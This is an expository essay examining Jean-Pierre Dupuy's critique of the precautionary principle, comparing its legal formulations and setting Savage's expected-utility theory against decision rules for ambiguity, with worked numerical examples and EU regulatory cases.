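# Dupuy's critique of the precautionary principle as a response to catastrophic uncertainty

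## The precautionary principle and Dupuy's objections to it

Under the precautionary principle, a rule of environmental and health policy, a lack of scientific certainty about a serious or irreversible harm is no reason to delay measures against it. German lawmakers applied an early form, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the 1970s, when they restricted substances they suspected of damaging the environment before anyone had proved the link. The principle has since entered international declarations, European Union law and the French constitution.

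The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who has taught at the École Polytechnique in Paris and at Stanford, thinks the precautionary principle is a bad response to a real problem. He accepts that humanity faces dangers to which scientists cannot assign probabilities. Without calling for less caution, he objects that people who follow the principle still reason like insurers, and that such reasoning fails for catastrophes without precedent.

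Dupuy made the case at length in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé. Quand l'impossible est certain* (2002), roughly "For an enlightened doomsaying: when the impossible is certain". The presentation of a review by Delannoy, in *Tenir l'impossible pour certain*, traces the book's starting point to Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society, and to the idea that the prevailing model of development contains the seeds of its own destruction. A second influence is the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted a new ethics for an age of powerful technology. Dupuy then wrote two papers with Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher of physics, on nanotechnology (2004) and climate change (2005). Both propose replacing precaution with what they call ongoing normative assessment. A 2007 article sets out his three separate objections to the principle.

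### Five versions of the principle

Diplomats, legislators and campaigners have worded the principle quite differently, and Dupuy's criticism applies much more strongly to some versions than to others.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is among the mildest versions of the precautionary principle. Under it, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much for what it achieves, or because the country lacks the means, since states must take precautions only according to their capabilities.

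France wrote its own definition of precaution into statute in 1995, in a law that lawyers call the Barnier law after Michel Barnier, then environment minister. The final text of the bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif au renforcement de la protection de l'environnement* (1995), lists precaution as the first of four principles. Under this principle, a lack of certainty, given current knowledge, must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures, at an economically acceptable cost, against a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment.

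Sainteny (2020), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, points out that the Rio Declaration requires damage that is serious *or* irreversible, while the French law requires both, so a serious but reversible harm falls outside it. He also counts the cost condition as a French peculiarity, which is less convincing. The French translation of the Declaration that he quotes has *mesures effectives*, but the English text has "cost-effective measures", so the Declaration already included a cost condition in 1992.

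The Wingspread statement is far more demanding. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on it in January 1998 at the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the full text. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causal links. The proponent of the activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. The statement sets no minimum for how serious the threatened harm must be and does not mention acceptable cost. The participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. Dupuy's remark that applications of the principle usually amount to a "glorified version"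 of cost-benefit analysis therefore fits this version worst, at least as its drafters meant it.

It fits the Commission's version best. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) places precaution inside risk management, the stage at which officials decide what to do about a hazard. Officials may invoke the principle only once someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Their measures must then pass the tests that apply to all risk management:

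- proportionality to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen
- equal treatment of comparable situations
- consistency with earlier measures in similar cases
- an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting
- review as the science develops

The Commission wants that examination to cover more than economics. It gives public health more weight than economic considerations, and it allows that a society may willingly pay more to protect something it values. It also accepts that the right response is sometimes to do nothing and sometimes to impose a total ban. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them. Officials may place a similar burden of proof on other producers case by case, but the Commission refuses to make this a general rule.

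France gave precaution constitutional rank in 2005 through the Charter of the Environment (Journal officiel de la République française, *LOI constitutionnelle no 2005-205 du 1er mars 2005*, 2005). Article 5 of the Charter applies only to public authorities. When damage that remains uncertain "in the state of scientific knowledge" could gravely and irreversibly affect the environment, they must ensure that procedures for assessing the risk are in place and adopt "provisional and proportionate" measures. The Charter therefore creates a positive duty, which the Rio text does not. It also drops the Barnier law's reference to cost and adds that the measures are temporary.

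The Constitutional Council's English translation of the *Charter for the Environment* mistranslates *incertaine* as "unpredictable". The error matters here because Dupuy's first charge depends on the difference between what scientists do not know yet and what nobody could ever predict. The French wording is tied to the current state of knowledge, so it concerns the former.

### Prevention and precaution

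European and French law treat precaution and prevention as separate principles. Prevention is action against a danger whose existence and mechanism are already established, such as avalanches. The Barnier law, for example, allows the state to expropriate exposed property where a foreseeable landslide, avalanche or torrential flood seriously threatens lives, provided that protecting the inhabitants in another way would cost more than the compensation.

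Precaution applies when the danger itself is still a hypothesis. The Commission gives the ozone layer as an example. Governments signed a first convention to protect it in 1985, when chemists had a theory of how chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone but had not confirmed what was happening over Antarctica.

People often confuse precaution with prevention. Sainteny recalls that a Paris–Dakar rally organiser defended a cancellation over a terrorist threat as the "pure and simple" application of the precautionary principle. But the organisers had identified the threat and could assess its consequences, so this was prevention, or ordinary prudence.

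A 2000 report to the French prime minister by the biologist Philippe Kourilsky and the jurist Geneviève Viney distinguished "known" risks, which call for prevention, from "potential" risks, which call for precaution. Dupuy prefers "hypothetical" to "potential", because these risks are conjectural and may not exist. He equates the report's distinction with the older one in economics between risk and uncertainty. The two distinctions are close but not identical. Nuclear war, for example, is an established danger with a well-understood mechanism, but there is no record of past nuclear wars between armed rivals from which to calculate its probability. It would therefore be a known danger in the report's sense and an uncertainty in the economists' sense.

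### Risk, uncertainty and expected utility

The economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to 1921, when Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew it independently. A *risk* is a possible harm whose probability someone can estimate, classically from observed frequencies, as a motor insurer can with records of a million drivers. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, no well-founded probability is available.

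A *subjective probability* is a number that expresses a person's degree of belief, and it need not be based on a frequency. Someone can be 70% confident that a particular treaty will survive the decade, even though there is no series of identical treaties to count. The statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory of choice on such numbers in the 1950s, and Dupuy's first objection is largely to that theory's influence.

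*Expected utility* is the standard way of combining probabilities with values. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest total. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with uncertainty*, use an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who let people choose between a sure win of $30 and an 80% chance of winning $45. If value is proportional to money, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 45 = 36, which is more than 30, but 78% of people took the sure $30.

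That choice alone does not show that they are irrational. Utility measures what money is worth to a person, and a second $30 may be worth less than the first. If utility grows with the square root of the sum, the sure win has an expected utility of about 5.48 and the gamble about 5.37, so taking the $30 is correct. Dupuy and Grinbaum's comment that the gamble has the higher expected utility is therefore true only under an assumption about how people value money.

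The same arithmetic applies to spending on protection, where it shows why missing probabilities are a serious problem. Suppose that a measure costs 30 and fully averts a loss of 45,000, and that value is proportional to money. The measure is worth its price if the probability of the loss exceeds 30 ÷ 45,000, or one in 1,500. Under this rule, it is worth buying at a probability of one in 1,000, where the expected loss is 45, but not at one in 2,000, where the expected loss is 22.5. Insurers can use their records to distinguish these two probabilities for a house fire, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the decision depends on a difference that nobody can observe.

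### The definition under attack

In the 2007 article, Dupuy quotes a definition of the precautionary principle and credits it to the 1992 Maastricht treaty. Two years earlier, he and Grinbaum had credited the same English sentence to the Barnier law.

The earlier attribution is correct, because the sentence translates the definition in the French bill clause by clause. The Maastricht treaty does not define the principle. Its environment clause, quoted in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Government Positions*, states only that Community policy shall rest on the precautionary principle, preventive action, correction of damage at source and the rule that the polluter pays. The renumbered article in the European Union's *Treaty establishing the European Community (Amsterdam consolidated version)* (1997) has the same list, and the Commission confirmed in 2000 that the treaty prescribes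 the principle without defining it.

The error matters because Dupuy builds on the wording. He finds the text "torn" between economic calculation, expressed in terms of effectiveness, proportion and reasonable cost, and an awareness that uncertain and irreversible damage has changed the conditions of decision. He could have made a similar point about the treaty, which in a neighbouring paragraph requires the Community to take account of the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting. But the phrases he singles out come from one national statute, and according to Sainteny's comparison, French law is stricter about when the principle applies than the international and European texts are. Criticism of those phrases does not automatically apply to the Wingspread statement, which has neither a proportionality test nor a cost limit.

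Dupuy mentions one objection to the principle's wording but does not press it. If the damage is unknown, he asks, how can anyone say which measure is proportionate to it, and "by what coefficient"? The Commission partly answers this by asking for measures proportionate to the *level of protection* a society has chosen, which is a political decision that can be made before the science is settled. Officials can know how much safety they are aiming for without knowing the size of the danger, but they still need some estimate of the danger to judge whether a given measure would deliver that much safety. Because the difficulty remains, Dupuy was probably too quick to leave it aside.

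### The three charges

Dupuy rests his case on three other arguments, which he presents in this order:

1. Defenders of precaution treat uncertainty as a gap in present knowledge, whereas the uncertainty surrounding new catastrophes is objective: it comes from the structure of the systems involved and from human finitude, and research cannot remove it.
2. They take their standard of judgement from probability, by which a reasonable bet remains reasonable even if it loses, whereas the moral judgement of a choice can properly depend on how things turn out.
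3. They suppose that uncertainty is what keeps people from acting, whereas the real obstacle is that people cannot believe in the coming catastrophe, even when they know about it.

Dupuy calls the third objection the most important and centres his summary on it in *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying* (Dupuy, 2013). It is also the easiest to separate from the others. The first two are philosophical claims about what uncertainty is and how to judge decisions under it, while the third is mainly a claim about human beings, and evidence of how people and governments behaved before real disasters can count for or against it.

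The third charge is in some tension with the first. In the first, Dupuy argues that the uncertainty is deeper than the principle's defenders realise, but in the third he writes that there is no uncertainty, "or very little", and that it serves at most as an alibi. Perhaps he means that experts can be confident that a disaster is coming without being able to predict its date or form, as with a financial bubble that everyone expects to burst. His remarks on climate change fit that reading, but it would not cover a technology whose dangers are disputed, where it is uncertain whether there will be any catastrophe at all.

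## How uncertainty turns into ordinary risk calculation

Dupuy's first charge includes an argument that precaution has no reasoning of its own. People who lack a probability can supply one from their own beliefs, and from then on they calculate just as they would with a known risk. The argument has four steps:

1. Knight and Keynes separated risk from uncertainty.
2. Kourilsky and Viney based the difference between prevention and precaution on a similar separation, between known and potential risks.
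3. Savage proved that anyone who chooses consistently, in his sense, acts as if every uncertain event had a probability. For the purposes of choice, the separation then disappears.
4. Officials who apply the precautionary principle therefore do what they would have done anyway, which is to compare expected costs with expected benefits.

Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude from this that the principle is "just a special case" of Bayesianism, the approach that treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. In his 2007 article, Dupuy claims only that applications of the principle "generally" come down to cost-benefit analysis. This weaker claim could be true of how most officials apply the principle even if the principle itself is not a special case of Bayesianism.

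### Known and potential risks

Kourilsky and Viney's distinction between known and potential risks was less sharp than Dupuy's argument suggests. According to Encinas de Munagorri (2000) in *Le principe de précaution*, a commentary for the French research ministry, they called a risk known if it had already caused damage, and potential if people supposed, without being certain, that it could. The commentary adds that they had already doubted, as Dupuy later did, that "potential" was the right word.

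Dupuy mocked a draft of the French Charter of the Environment for defining prevention as action against a "certain risk" of damage. The drafters had confused knowing the probability of damage with being certain that damage would occur.

Kourilsky and Viney wrote that precaution can be understood as an extension of the methods of prevention to uncertain risks, and they gave cost-benefit analysis a prominent place among the ways of weighing interests. They had therefore brought precaution close to prevention without relying on Savage. Encinas de Munagorri concludes that the two kinds of risk lie on a continuum. A potential risk becomes a known one when the harm occurs, as happened when French patients received contaminated blood, and a known risk can remain partly uncertain and so call for both prevention and precaution.

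Encinas de Munagorri was also sceptical about the calculations. Without enough data, analysts can hardly compare costs and benefits rigorously, especially when both are spread over many people and many years, as with global warming. Dupuy's weaker claim fits this report well because, for cases where the data are poor, it recommended the kind of analysis he criticises.

### Savage's theorem

Savage published his theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described an option as a list that gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and carrying a useless object if it does not. A person ranks all such options, including imaginary ones, and Savage laid down axioms for that ranking. They require, among other things, that the person can compare any two options, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also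 prefers A to C.

He proved that if a person's ranking of options satisfies all his axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities for the states, together with utilities for the outcomes, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An observer can work out these numbers from the person's choices, even if the person doesn't have them in mind. Suppose someone is indifferent between two bets with the same prize. One pays if a certain dam fails within ten years, and the other pays if a white ball is drawn from an urn with 3 white balls and 97 black ones. That person's probability for the dam's failure is 3%, even if no dam of that type has ever failed.

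The most important axiom here is the *sure-thing principle*. Dupuy (2004) states it informally in *Les rêves de la raison*: if I prefer *a* to *b* when X is true, and also when X is false, I should prefer *a* to *b* when I do not know whether X is true. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the next election. According to the principle, he should buy it without waiting for the result.

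Under the formal version of Savage's sure-thing principle, states in which two options have the same outcome should make no difference to the choice between them. Suppose someone would rather bet on a dam failing than on a reactor failing, for the same prize. Now let both bets also pay out if a certain bridge collapses, and assume at most one of the three accidents can happen. Since both bets pay the same if the bridge collapses, the person must still prefer the one that includes the dam. Probabilities behave in the same way, because if the dam's failure is more probable than the reactor's, adding the bridge's probability to both leaves their order unchanged. Savage used his other axioms to turn this ordering into exact probabilities.

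The theorem holds only for people who accept the axioms. Someone who rejects the sure-thing principle need not have any such probabilities, and Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many thoughtful people violate it when they bet on unknown odds. The theorem also does not help anyone choose the right numbers. One official may put the chance of an accident at one in a million and another at one in ten, and both can satisfy every axiom.

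In his 2004 preface to a collection on precaution, Dupuy corrects contributors who thought that rational choice theory requires perfect knowledge of the probabilities. In Savage's theory, probabilities describe the coherence of a person's choices, not regularities in nature, so there are no true probabilities for a person to know. Dupuy thinks this is why the theory is so general and so hard to get away from. He adds that most economists who write about precaution still work within it, though this claim does not extend to the people who draft or apply laws.

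### Two experts and one loss

A small example shows how the distinction disappears. Two equally trusted experts estimate the chance of an accident that would cause a loss of 1,000. One puts it at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100. An official who follows Savage gives each estimate a weight of one half:

½ × 0.0001 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.00505

One official averages two incompatible opinions about the probability of an accident and gets 0.00505. The accident would cause a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 0.00505 × 1,000 = 5.05. Another official has long records for a different installation, which show that the same accident happens there in 0.505% of cases. The expected loss is again 5.05. If value is proportional to money, both officials should pay up to 5.05 for a measure that reliably prevents the accident, although only the second knows the probability.

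Neither expert would recommend that figure, since the optimist's estimate implies an expected loss of 0.1 and the pessimist's implies 10. The pessimist's estimate also contributes 99% of the average, so the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the official gives it.

Dupuy says that no difference remains between such cases. He is right about a single decision that officials must make at once, but not if they can learn something first. Suppose the protective measure costs 4 and a study could establish which expert is right. Without the study, the official buys the measure and pays 4. With it, the official pays 4 if the pessimist is right and otherwise accepts an expected loss of 0.1, for an average of 2.05. The study is therefore worth up to 1.95. For the installation with long records, there is no disagreement to settle, so such a study is worth nothing.

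After one accident, the official with two experts should become about 99% confident in the pessimist and raise the estimated chance of another accident from 0.505% to 0.99%. The official with long records should hardly change the estimate.

A follower of Savage therefore has a reason to fund research and keep measures provisional under uncertainty, and much less reason when the probability is well established. Research and provisional measures are also central to the European and French versions of precaution. A Bayesian can explain why those features make sense, which gives Dupuy and Grinbaum's "special case" claim some support, but precaution and prevention still differ in practice. The difference is smallest for a catastrophe that can happen only once, since nobody can learn from earlier accidents. Officials would have to rely on research, which Dupuy doubts can remove the uncertainty.

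### Fitting a measure to an unknown harm

The precautionary principle brings in risk calculation by requiring measures to be proportionate to the harm. Dupuy objects that no measure can be proportionate to an unknown harm. He adds that nobody could say whether the harm would be grave or irreversible, or what adequate prevention would cost. If the cost were "unacceptable", officials would still have to choose between protecting the economy and preventing the catastrophe.

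The point about gravity is the most damaging because the French definition limits precaution to grave and irreversible harm. If officials cannot judge a harm's gravity, they do not know whether the principle applies.

Suppose the two experts also disagree about the loss, with one estimating 1,000 and the other 1,000,000. The expected loss then lies anywhere between 0.1 and 10,000, depending on which estimates officials combine. A measure that costs 50 is 500 times too expensive at the low end of that range and well worth the money at the high end. Officials can get a single figure by weighting each estimate, but they are then reasoning as Savage describes. If they refuse to weight the estimates, they have no single figure to which they can match the measure.

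Officials may not need to estimate the size of a harm to compare precautions. The European Commission wants them to consider less restrictive measures that would achieve an equivalent level of protection, such as reducing exposure or tightening controls. To do this, they only have to rank the measures. An official can know that a filter keeps a chemical out of drinking water as effectively as a ban would, without knowing how many people the chemical would otherwise harm.

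This answer fails when nobody knows whether a milder measure would work. The Commission accepts that an incomplete assessment can greatly reduce the options. Dupuy's objection is therefore weak for a pollutant if officials know how to limit exposure to it, but strong for a danger whose mechanism nobody understands. The French economist Olivier Godard defends proportionality even for such dangers.

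### Effects that are not risks

In his 2004 preface, Dupuy makes a broader complaint, which does not depend on Savage. He had been trying to assess nanotechnology and its convergence with biotechnology and information technology, and he came to see the word "risk" itself as a trap. Dupuy thinks that a risk requires three things:

- a possible harm, which people agree to count as negative
- some degree of likelihood, which need not be a probability
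- a population of individuals whose gains and losses in well-being measure the harm

The United States' National Science Foundation had said that nanotechnology would bring about a change of civilisation. Dupuy doubts that anyone could say whether such a change is good or bad, how likely it is, or what it would do to the sum of everyone's well-being. He lists five kinds of effects that he thinks risk analysis leaves out:

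- **Power:** a handful of firms gain control over the conditions for producing and reproducing life, and global inequality deepens.
- **Nature:** researchers redefine nature, life and mind as machines, so that the idea of going too far in altering nature loses its meaning.
- **Knowledge:** scientists come to know nature by remaking it, and the difference between a scientist and an engineer disappears.
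- **Ethics:** people need stronger moral judgement than ever while they adopt a picture of themselves as mechanisms.
- **Categories:** the distinctions between non-living things, living things and artefacts break down.

Dupuy claims that these effects meet none of his three conditions. That is an exaggeration for the effects on power, because most people would count new forms of poverty as a harm, and it is usually possible to say who suffers from them. His claim is more convincing for changes in how people understand nature or themselves, because these could also change the standards by which people judge the outcome.

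Dupuy fears that the word "risk" will lose any specific meaning, because critics have to call their concerns "risks" to get a hearing. Another contributor to the volume, Barbara Bordogna Petriccione, points out that under international trade law, a state can hardly oppose an innovation except on the ground of its risks. Those risks must be scientifically established and concern something everyone values, essentially health and the environment. A government could not justify a moratorium by arguing that the research changes our image of the human person.

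Promoters of a technology can also use the word "risk". In the official reports on nanotechnology that Dupuy read, the first risk was always that of not being in the race. He concedes that governments have solid reasons to fear losing an industrial and military competition on which jobs, growth and defence depend. But he writes that once they include this fear in the calculation, the outcome is decided from the start.

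In the earlier example, suppose that a moratorium would prevent the accident the two experts disagree about, so its expected benefit is 5.05. If officials also assume that it creates a 10% chance of losing markets worth 1,000, its expected cost is 100. Even if the pessimist is right and the benefit is 10, the expected cost is ten times the benefit, so further research into the accident would probably not change the decision.

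Lost markets are a real cost, however, and leaving them out would bias an assessment in the other direction. Dupuy's argument is a good reason to examine the estimate of that cost as critically as the estimate of the accident, but not to ignore the cost. The official definitions of the precautionary principle apply to threats to the environment or health, so a government cannot invoke the principle against the danger of losing the race, though it can count that danger among the costs of a precautionary measure.

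Officials can also be biased towards precaution. Encinas de Munagorri notes that the media and the public often press for it, and that authorities have more to fear from liability for too little precaution than for too much.

### Whether officials reason as Savage describes

Several passages in the European Commission's communication of 2000 support Dupuy's critique. The Commission writes that if missing data make it impossible to characterise a risk, measures should be comparable to those in equivalent areas "in which all the scientific data are available". Officials are thus supposed to treat an uncertain danger like a known one that resembles it, but a catastrophe without precedent may have no suitable comparison.

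The Commission also tells officials to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and of not acting. For catastrophes, this could work even worse than expected utility does. If a disaster has a 1% chance, the most likely consequence of not acting is that no disaster occurs, whereas an expected-utility calculation would at least include 1% of the loss.

But the Commission does not ask officials to assign probabilities in the way Savage's theory implies. It says officials should not use the lack of a quantitative estimate of the probability of harm to justify inaction, and should take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible. It asks for an economic cost-benefit analysis only where appropriate and possible. It also cites a World Trade Organization dispute over growth hormones, in which the Appellate Body rejected the idea that a risk assessment must be quantitative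 and establish a minimum degree of risk.

Some other French bodies did not share Kourilsky and Viney's view of precaution. An official opinion, *Avis n° 2000-01 (mars 2000) sur le principe de précaution*, called their conception relatively narrow and criticised it for leaving out sustainable development. *L'expertise dans les champs du principe de précaution*, from the French sustainable development institute Iddri, applies the principle to potential risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Supporters of that view reject the third step of Dupuy's argument.

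Legal practice also departs from Savage in how much evidence it requires. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European laws and court decisions. They found that legislators followed the Commission's guidance inconsistently, while judges were more consistent and generally required plausible evidence of a potential hazard. A Bayesian who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion should count an expected loss of 1,000, however speculative the danger. A court that requires plausible evidence may give the same danger no weight. Once the evidence is sufficient, officials can act without estimating the probability. These differences are probably the best reason to reject the claim that precaution is just a special case of Bayesianism.

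Garnett and Parsons cite critics who make the opposite complaint to Dupuy's. They argue that the precautionary principle makes officials focus on worst cases instead of rationally weighing risks and benefits.

The European Union's restrictions on neonicotinoid insecticides show how officials reason in practice. According to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), two studies in *Science* in March 2012 suggested that ordinary levels of two of these substances could seriously affect colonies of honeybees and bumblebees. The European Food Safety Authority replied in June that the concentrations in the experiments were higher than those normally found in nectar, and that more research was necessary.

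The authority completed a fuller assessment in January 2013. It identified high acute risks to bees from several uses of clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, for example from dust when maize is sown, and listed many gaps in the data. The Commission restricted the three substances in May.

Under the regulation, regulators may approve a substance only if an appropriate risk assessment has established that honeybees' exposure will be negligible, or that the substance will have no unacceptable effects on the survival and development of colonies. Missing data therefore count against the product. Officials can apply this legal test without weighing the expected damage against the cost of the restrictions or estimating how likely colonies are to collapse, although someone still has to judge which effects are "unacceptable".

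The court upheld these restrictions in May 2018, but on the same day it annulled most of the Commission's measures against another insecticide, fipronil. The Commission had imposed the fipronil measures without a prior impact assessment, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). Dupuy is therefore right that European officials must examine the consequences of precautionary measures, and that a court may strike a measure down if they have not. But his argument from Savage also requires officials to assign each consequence a probability, and they can examine consequences without doing that.

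The bee case is only a partial test of his charge, since scientists had already identified some acute risks and knew how bees came into contact with the insecticides. The Council of the European Union had less evidence of harm in an earlier case, when it banned certain antibiotics in animal feed because bacteria might develop a resistance that would make related drugs useless for people. Nobody had then proved a link between this use and resistance in humans, Times Higher Education reports. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, argued that the Council had misapplied the precautionary principle and made errors in assessing the risk. A court rejected all its claims in September 2002, according to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme. But specialist bodies had warned of a specific mechanism in this case too, so it is not evidence of how officials would treat a catastrophe that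 nobody could describe in advance.

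## Decision rules that keep uncertainty apart from risk

Dupuy and Grinbaum claimed that after Savage, economists and decision theorists "were destined to abandon" the distinction between risk and uncertainty. This is fair for most of economics. Gilboa and Marinacci write in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011) that the view that people can and should put a probability on anything uncertain has dominated economic theory since the mid-twentieth century. They add that probably nobody outside economics has adopted this view with such "religious zeal".

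The claim is wrong about decision theory. Several theorists proposed rules for choosing without probabilities around 1950, and Savage published one in 1951, three years before his theorem. Others have since built theories with axioms as explicit as his, in which unknown probabilities stay unknown. The economist Claude Henry helped apply such theories to the precautionary principle in 2002, the year Dupuy's book came out.

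### Choosing without any probabilities

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology that might prove catastrophic. The numbers below are utilities, so they already reflect how much each outcome matters.

| | Technology is safe | Technology is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 60 | 50 |

If *p* is the probability that the technology is catastrophic, proceeding has an expected utility of 100 − 1,100*p*, and holding back has an expected utility of 60 − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is 40 ÷ 1,090, or about 3.7%. An official who follows Savage proceeds below that probability and holds back above it.

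*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for proceeding and 50 for holding back, so an official who follows maximin holds back whatever the probability of catastrophe, even if it is one in a billion. The official would also hold back if the worst outcome of proceeding were 49.

*Minimax regret*, the rule Savage published in 1951, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an outcome and the best one available in the same circumstances. If the technology is safe, holding back gives up 40. If it is catastrophic, proceeding leaves society 1,050 worse off than holding back. The official therefore holds back. Lost benefits do count under this rule, and the official would proceed if a safe technology were worth more than 1,110.

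Minimax regret has an odd flaw, however. Adding an option that the official would not choose can change the decision between the other options. Suppose engineers propose a more aggressive version of the technology, worth 1,200 if safe and −5,000 if not. Its largest regret is 5,050, so the official rejects it. But its possible gain of 1,200 raises the largest regret for holding back to 1,140, while the largest regret for proceeding with the original version is 1,100, so the official switches to proceeding with the original version.

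### Ellsberg's urns

Officials often know something about a probability even if they cannot put a number on it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that reasonable people use such partial knowledge in ways that Savage's theory cannot represent.

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of the next ball pays $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities to the colours fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable, and adding yellow to both bets should leave that order unchanged, but people reverse it. In the earlier example of the dam and the reactor, adding the bridge did leave the order unchanged.

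Their choices are understandable, because they know that exactly 30 balls are red and exactly 60 are black or yellow, whereas the other two bets depend on a proportion nobody has told them. Decision theorists call this ignorance *ambiguity*. Maximin and minimax regret cannot explain these choices, because every bet has the same best and worst result.

Ellsberg offered his bets to leading theorists and let them reconsider their choices. Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, followed Savage's axioms. Others, including Savage himself, violated the axioms and stood by their choices. This posed a problem for the theory, because Savage had offered his axioms as rules people would want to follow on reflection. A minority preferred the bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought their preference just as reasonable. His experiment therefore supports treating unknown probabilities differently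 from known ones, but it does not show that people ought to be cautious about them.

Bayesians have a good reply, which Gilboa and Marinacci set out with a simpler example. One urn holds 50 white and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn. But anyone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, so paying extra to bet on the first looks like a waste of money.

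The coin works only because the person may bet on either colour for the same prize. A government facing a possible catastrophe cannot arrange to win if the catastrophe happens, and the government has no comparable reason to treat "safe" and "catastrophic" as equally likely.

Gilboa and Marinacci also show how far estimates can diverge even when data are plentiful. In 2010, five medical calculators gave ten-year risks of heart disease ranging from 25% to 53% for a 70-year-old male smoker with given cholesterol and blood pressure, and from 11% to 27% for a woman with the same measurements. Savage's axioms would require each patient to adopt a single figure. If there were compelling reasons for a particular figure, other people should accept it too, and without such reasons it is not obviously rational to base an important decision on it.

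### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler developed this idea into a full theory in 1989. In their theory, a person has a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one. The person works out the expected utility of an option *f* under each distribution *P* in the set, and values the option at the lowest result:

V(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*u*(*f*)]

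Here *u* is the utility of an outcome and E_*P* is the average calculated with *P*. The rule, which theorists call *maxmin expected utility*, is to choose the option with the highest V.

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their formula from axioms. Under the standard independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which of the two is preferred. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option's result is certain. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either, because the mixture can serve as a hedge.

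The formula reproduces the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. The probability of black can be anything from 0 to two-thirds, so if value is proportional to money, the lowest expected values are:

- red: 33.3
- black: 0
- red or yellow: 33.3
- black or yellow: 66.7

Suppose experts put the chance of the technology being catastrophic between 0.1% and 10%. The lowest expected utility is −10 for proceeding and 59 for holding back, so the official holds back. If the experts' range is 0.1% to 3%, the figures are 67 and 59.7, and the official proceeds. Under maximin, by contrast, the official would proceed only if the evidence ruled out the catastrophe.

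Dupuy could object that the official has just adopted the most pessimistic expert's probability. That is true in this table, because both options look worst at the highest estimate, but it is not true in general. In the urn example, the person values a bet on black as if the probability of black were zero, and a bet on red or yellow as if it were two-thirds. No single probability of black would produce both choices.

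A range of probabilities can also settle a decision without a pessimistic rule. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the range, and "subjectively rational" if its minimum expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's minimum. With a range of 0.1% to 3%, proceeding meets both tests. With 0.1% to 10%, the estimates lie on both sides of 3.7%, so neither option is objectively rational and the official needs the maxmin rule to decide.

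That rule may seem too gloomy, since only the worst expected utility counts. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a formula that uses all of them:

V(*f*) = E_μ[φ(E_π[*u*(*f*)])]

The official first works out the option's expected utility under each candidate distribution π, then applies the function φ to each result and averages the results with weights μ, which express how plausible each candidate is. If φ is linear, this is ordinary expected utility with an averaged probability. If φ is concave, low expected utilities count for more, and the official is averse to ambiguity. One version is φ(*x*) = −(1/α)e^(−α*x*), where a larger α means more aversion. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin expected utility.

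Suppose two equally credible experts estimate the danger at 0.1% and 6%. The average is 3.05%, so an expected-utility maximiser proceeds, while an official who follows the maxmin rule holds back. In the smooth model, the same estimates can lead to either choice, depending on α. When α is 0.01, proceeding is worth as much as a certain 61.3, more than the 59.7 from holding back. When α is 0.02, proceeding is worth only 56.6, so the official holds back.

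Klibanoff and colleagues consider this separation of evidence from attitude the model's main advantage. Under the maxmin rule, a wide set of probabilities might reflect poor evidence or a fearful official, and an observer cannot tell which. The separation is attractive for public decisions because scientists can report how far estimates diverge and politicians can be accountable for how much caution they want.

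But the weights μ are subjective probabilities, so this model brings back part of what Dupuy objected to. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the model a new foundation and studied the special case in which the person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. It would be hard to believe this about a catastrophe that can happen only once.

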